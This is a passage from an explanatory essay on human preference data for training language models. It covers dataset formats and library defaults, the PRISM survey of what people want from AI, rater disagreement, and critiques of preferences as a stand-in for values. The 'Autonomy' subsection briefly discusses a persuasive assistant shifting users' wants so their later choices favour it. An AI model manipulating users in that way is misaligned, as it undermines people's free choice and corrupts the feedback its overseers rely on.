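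Libraries probably have a modest effect on what researchers collect and a larger one on what reaches training. Cui and colleagues published all of UltraFeedback's ratings, and NVIDIA published HelpSteer3's written reasons. In both cases the information was lost later, when someone converted the data or wrote a loader for it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Counting datasets is an obvious first way to measure how common each format is. Hugging Face's *Direct Preference Optimization Datasets* gathers 5,007 datasets from the Hub that have "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected" columns. But a search by column name counts copies separately (UltraFeedback alone has at least five paired versions) and misses HH-RLHF, which has no separate prompt column. Hugging Face's *Preference Datasets for KTO* is a hand-picked collection of only five, so comparing the two counts would be meaningless. A fair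 comparison would run the same automatic search for each of TRL's dataset types, remove the copies and sort the results by date.

A new method and its trainer often appear at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. If KTO datasets multiplied after TRL first supported KTO, the cause could have been the trainer or the KTO paper. The promotion of KTO in the summer of 2026 is a cleaner test, since the method was already two years old. A jump in new single-label datasets that autumn, with no similar jump for step labels, would suggest that a library's support matters. Researchers would have to check the earlier trend, because Hugging Face promotes trainers that people are already using more. They would also have to exclude split pairs like those in "kto-mix-14k", which add files but no new judgments.

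Another approach is to compare the feedback a paper reports collecting with the data released. If many teams gather rankings or reasons and publish only pairs, the format probably discards information that people were willing to provide. If most teams only ask raters for a choice, the more likely explanation is cost, or that the habit of using pairs has spread to the rating screen. *Datasets for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, sorts preference datasets by whether the feedback came from votes, rankings, scores or something else, so part of this work has already been done.

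Arbitrary settings could provide the most specific evidence that a library's defaults shape datasets. Nothing about human preferences makes 1,024 tokens a natural length for a conversation. If preference datasets made after TRL adopted that limit contain unusually many examples just below it, and older ones don't, then dataset makers have been fitting their data to the library. Researchers could test this again if the default changed, because the cluster should move with it.

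## Which human values go missing

A click on one of two replies doesn't show what a person would ask for if they could ask for anything. PRISM, one of the datasets discussed earlier, offers some evidence on this. It also asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to imagine giving an AI model its core principles and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should and shouldn't behave.

### What people ask for in their own words

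Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they mention. The researchers used ValueCompass, a list of values that draws on a widely used psychological theory, and added two that kept coming up: acting like a human and seeking a relationship with the user. An answer scored 1 on a value if it asked for that value, −1 if it asked for the opposite, and 0 if it was mixed or unclear. One researcher coded every answer, and a second independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's κ = 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the counts are approximate.

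| What people mentioned | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Kindness and support | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Being easy to understand | 291 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful reasoning | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting to the user or setting | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Fairness | 173 | 4 | 0 |
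| Considering a range of views | 155 | 0 | 1 |
| Acting like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails and moderation | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Taking sides or influencing users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other value reached a quarter. But the answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention fairness may still want it. The question also invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different settings, which probably raised the number who mentioned it. Everyone in the sample was an English-speaking online worker, and few were from the Global South.

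Even the people who asked for truthfulness didn't all want the same thing. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted every side of an issue so they could decide for themselves, while others wanted reliable sources and the consensus of experts. A smaller group trusted processes such as peer review. Some wanted the truth even when it was unpopular, and a few of them complained of censorship or political correctness.

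These definitions all rule out an invented book title, but they conflict on questions such as whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. One rater will choose the reply that reports the majority view among economists, another will choose the one that gives the dissenters equal space, and both will say they chose the truthful answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale doubt that a single reward model can capture this disagreement. They are probably right about contested questions, but many ordinary questions of accuracy aren't contested.

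They also argue that binary comparisons can't capture conditions, such as a participant's request that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". This goes too far, because a preference pair includes the prompt. A developer can write one pair where the user makes no special request and the plain reply wins, and another where the user asks for a friendly chat and the warm reply wins. A model can learn the condition from enough such pairs.

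### When raters disagree

People who want opposite things are harder to accommodate. Of the participants with a clear view on whether an AI should act like a human, 131 wanted it to and 76 didn't. If they all compared a chatty reply with a plain one and chose accordingly, the chatty reply would win 63% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry model would score it higher by log(131/76), or about 0.54.

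The formula for the best model under the RLHF objective, given in the first section, shows what training does with that lead. It multiplies the odds of the chatty reply by exp(0.54/β). If the reference model was equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.1, the odds become about 230 to 1, and the trained model writes the chatty reply 99.6% of the time. More than a third of people would then almost never get the reply they prefer. The pairs recorded their votes correctly. The objective produced the near-unanimity, because it rewards high scores and has no term for matching the split among raters. (With β = 1, the model would write the chatty reply 63% of the time.)

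Many datasets lose minority views before training starts. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference datasets either have one rater per example or combine several raters' judgments into a single label. They use "human label variation", a term from Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), to mean disagreement that arises because a question is subjective or has more than one plausible answer, not because a rater made a mistake.

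Raters seem to disagree often. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 study cited by Xu and colleagues, found disagreement in more than 30% of examples in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error, so training raters better wouldn't remove the disagreement in over 22% of all examples. Not all of these are conflicts of values, since raters can also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous or because they prefer responses of different lengths.

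Keeping every vote would help, and the usual format allows it. If three raters prefer A and two prefer B, a developer can record the votes as five rows. But without a field identifying the rater, nobody can tell whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Suppose ten raters split six to four on each of two prompts. If their choices on the two prompts are unrelated, one or two people will probably be in the minority both times. If the same four people are in the minority both times, they may share a value that the majority doesn't, but the vote totals would be the same in either case.

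Xu and colleagues think developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself, whether or not it improves accuracy. They want developers to recruit raters as good surveys do, with quotas for underrepresented groups, and to release each rater's judgments. The HelpSteer2 dataset first came out with only average scores, and its creators later added the individual ones. Where a system has to give one answer, Xu and colleagues suggest recording the disagreement in the reasoning, much as courts issue a binding ruling and publish the dissents. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and they acknowledge that these measures would cost more.

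### What the research means by "values"

Researchers often say that preference training aligns a model with human values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers to find out what that means. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable. In addition, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% didn't say which group of people the values belonged to.

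The choice of papers explains part of this. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, including Christiano's 2017 study and the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing. All four starting papers are about learning from preferences, so the papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences too.

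The 79% is also less certain than it looks. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22, because two people who both usually answer "no" will often agree anyway. They agreed more reliably on whether a paper treated values as measurable (κ = 0.54).

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, found a similar pattern in a separate sample of 281 papers, which they collected by searching the main computational linguistics archive by keyword. When their annotators labeled what each paper was trying to align, the most common label was "underspecified". The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as learning from preferences and typically dealt with values only indirectly, through ratings. The annotators saw only titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may define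 their aims in the full text.

Both reviews describe papers, and a team can collect excellent data on honesty without defining it. But without a definition, the team will struggle to check whether training preserved honesty.

### Are preferences too thin?

Some philosophers and AI researchers think better data collection can't solve the problem, because preferences are the wrong kind of thing to represent values. Smart and colleagues summarize a 2024 critique by Zhi-Xuan and others, who call the usual approach "preferentist". In this account, the approach rests on three assumptions: that preferences represent values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching an AI system to preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

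In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that choices reflect impulses, habits, addictions and social pressure as well as values. Someone may put a career before relationships out of ambition or because other people expect it, and the choice looks the same either way. Lambert traces similar doubts to the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who added in 1984 that people also have preferences about their preferences. For example, a person who asks a chatbot for flattery every night may wish they didn't, but their choices won't reveal that wish.

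Edelman and colleagues also object that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. One group might rank free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation first because it protects people's dignity. The two groups could argue over these reasons and perhaps find common ground, but their rankings alone make the dispute look like a difference in taste.

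Finally, they point out that possible comparisons are endless, so whoever designs the questions needs some theory of what people value. To find out whether someone has integrity, you have to know to ask about telling a painful truth or keeping a promise under pressure. This is a good point, but it also supports the other side, because if a designer with a theory of integrity chooses the right comparisons, the pairs may teach integrity quite well, even though the file has no field for it.

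Edelman and colleagues don't think written principles are enough either. The rule "be helpful" doesn't settle what a model should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They prefer "thick" models of value, which record how a value relates to reasons, social practices and other values. In one early method, people are interviewed about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. They say, though, that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

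### Pairs built to teach a set of values

The strongest reply to the critique is that preference pairs can teach almost any value if someone builds them for that purpose. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs built to teach a framework grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts looked for prompts on which existing models gave unacceptable answers, then wrote or approved better answers. A good answer had to separate facts from moral judgments, distinguish scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement, and question a prompt's assumptions where necessary. Pairing approved answers with unacceptable ones produced about 5,400 ordinary preference pairs. The experts also produced about 2,800 demonstrations, which are prompts with a good answer to imitate.

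They added this data to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model. Three of the experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each one.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training vs. added demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Standard training vs. added demonstrations and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
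| Added demonstrations vs. added demonstrations and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

Most of the gain came from the demonstrations. The preference pairs added only a small gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166), and the three experts' verdicts in that comparison agreed barely more often than chance. The improved models' answers were also more than twice as long as the original model's, which may have helped them win.

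This supports the reply less than it first seems to, but the test also made it hard for the pairs to have an effect. They made up only about 3% of the preference data. In 91% of them, the chosen response was an expert's answer, and the model had already trained on the experts' answers as demonstrations. Sencar and colleagues didn't train a model on the pairs without the demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how much a model could have learned from the pairs alone. It does show that people can express a detailed ethical framework in the standard format. The researchers had to leave out a few prompts on which the experts couldn't agree, so the data covers the hardest cases least.

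Better evidence that pairs can change a model's values comes from a case where the change was apparently unintended. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examines Olmo 3 7B after each stage of its training. The test has 43,960 questions that set one value against another, from a list of 265. The model's ranking of the values changed most during instruction tuning and DPO, and little during reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Values related to safety rose with instruction tuning, then fell with DPO, even though the developers had curated the pairs. (On this test, a model can score well on many safety values just by refusing to answer, so part of the change may be a change in how often it refuses.)

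### Finding the cause of each loss

A value can go missing because the data format has no field for it, because the raters don't hold it or can't recognize it, because their instructions don't mention it, or because the loss function doesn't account for it. The instructions are the hardest of these to examine. Lambert notes that labs normally don't release them, so outsiders often can't tell whether raters followed their own values or the company's.

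A reward model's values also depend on the pretrained model it is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models on one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", than those built on Meta's Llama, which favored words about individual goals and achievement. In one case, the same developer had used the same preference data for both, and the top answers were still "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the preference pairs can't explain this difference because they were identical.

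#### Truthfulness

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, training on UltraFeedback's pairs made a model much more truthful, while training on pairs from Chatbot Arena's voters barely changed its truthfulness. The format and the loss were the same in both cases, but the prompts, responses and judges differed, so the format is not the main problem.

Raters often can't spot a falsehood. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number. In two cases the participant chose the response with the most mistakes. Two cases are few, but they show how people who want the truth can train a model to be less truthful. Another participant dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda, and more time to check them would not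 have helped.

#### Pluralism

An assistant can be pluralistic by presenting several views in one reply. Single-turn preference pairs can teach this, and Sencar's framework required it for questions on which scholars disagree. If a model doesn't present several views, the likely causes are the raters and their instructions.

An assistant can also be pluralistic by giving different people different replies, but both the data format and the loss make this harder to learn. The usual file doesn't record who judged, and a single score per response favors the majority, as the 99.6% figure shows. It is less clear how much adding a field for the rater would help. The field barely improved predictions when Movva and colleagues used it to learn who prefers paragraphs to lists, though it might matter more for preferences about religion or politics. It also can't recover the views of people who were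 never recruited. The assistant would need to know something about the user as well, and 17 PRISM participants said they didn't want it to adapt to them.

#### Autonomy

In PRISM, 18% of participants didn't want an AI to influence people or take sides. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others were mainly worried about political or commercial bias, so the figure overstates the concern for autonomy. (ValueCompass has a separate "autonomy" category, but it covers an AI acting without human control.)

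Raters can prefer a reply that lays out the options to one that pushes a choice, but they may not do so unless asked. HH-RLHF's raters, for instance, slightly preferred direct advice to a clarifying question. Edelman and colleagues raise the deeper worry that a record of choices can't be used to distinguish a free choice from a manipulated one. If a persuasive assistant changes what its users want, their later clicks will count in its favor. This is a plausible argument about the training loss as well as the data, but Edelman and colleagues don't measure how often such manipulation happens.

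#### Long-term wellbeing

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues provides the clearest evidence on this list of why a value goes missing. With the same training method, feedback from simulated customers who knew how their purchase had turned out produced a far more beneficial chatbot than feedback given at the end of the chat. Preference pairs could record the better judgment, so the problem was asking for feedback too early.

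A purchase takes minutes to evaluate, whereas the effects of nightly conversations with a chatbot might take a year to appear. Edelman and colleagues base their argument about chatbots on an analogy with recommendation systems, which learn from clicks and keep people scrolling against their own deeper goals. A preference pair could still use a label collected a year later, but by then the person would have had hundreds of conversations, and it would be very hard to work out which reply was responsible.

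#### Humility

Only 12 of the 1,500 PRISM participants asked for a humble AI, but this understates the demand for humility. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted requests to admit uncertainty under two other categories, "careful reasoning" and "being easy to understand", which 18% and 19% of participants mentioned.

Preference pairs can reward an honest "I don't know", as the legal dataset by Franzone and colleagues did when evidence was missing. The problem more likely lies with raters and how developers combine their votes. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that side-by-side comparisons favor assertive answers. They also report a finding from *Diverging Preferences* that training on combined labels rewards a decisive answer equally whether the raters agreed or were split. Preserving the raters' disagreement in the labels would help with that. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research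 in which models' confidence was well calibrated before post-training and poorly calibrated afterwards, but post-training includes much more than preference pairs, so this doesn't identify the cause.

#### Giving reasons

Teaching an assistant to explain itself is easy with preference pairs, because the explanation is part of the response. Sencar's experts required each answer to include enough reasoning to make its conclusion understandable, and a rater can prefer such an answer to one that gives only the conclusion.

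Both the format and the loss leave out the rater's own reasons. RDPO used model-written explanations to make training more efficient, but Edelman and colleagues want people's reasons because they think a system that knows why people value honesty could apply that value to a situation nobody foresaw. They also think people who disagree could examine each other's reasons and sometimes change their minds. Their argument is fairly convincing, but their paper doesn't compare a model trained on people's reasons with one trained only on their choices.
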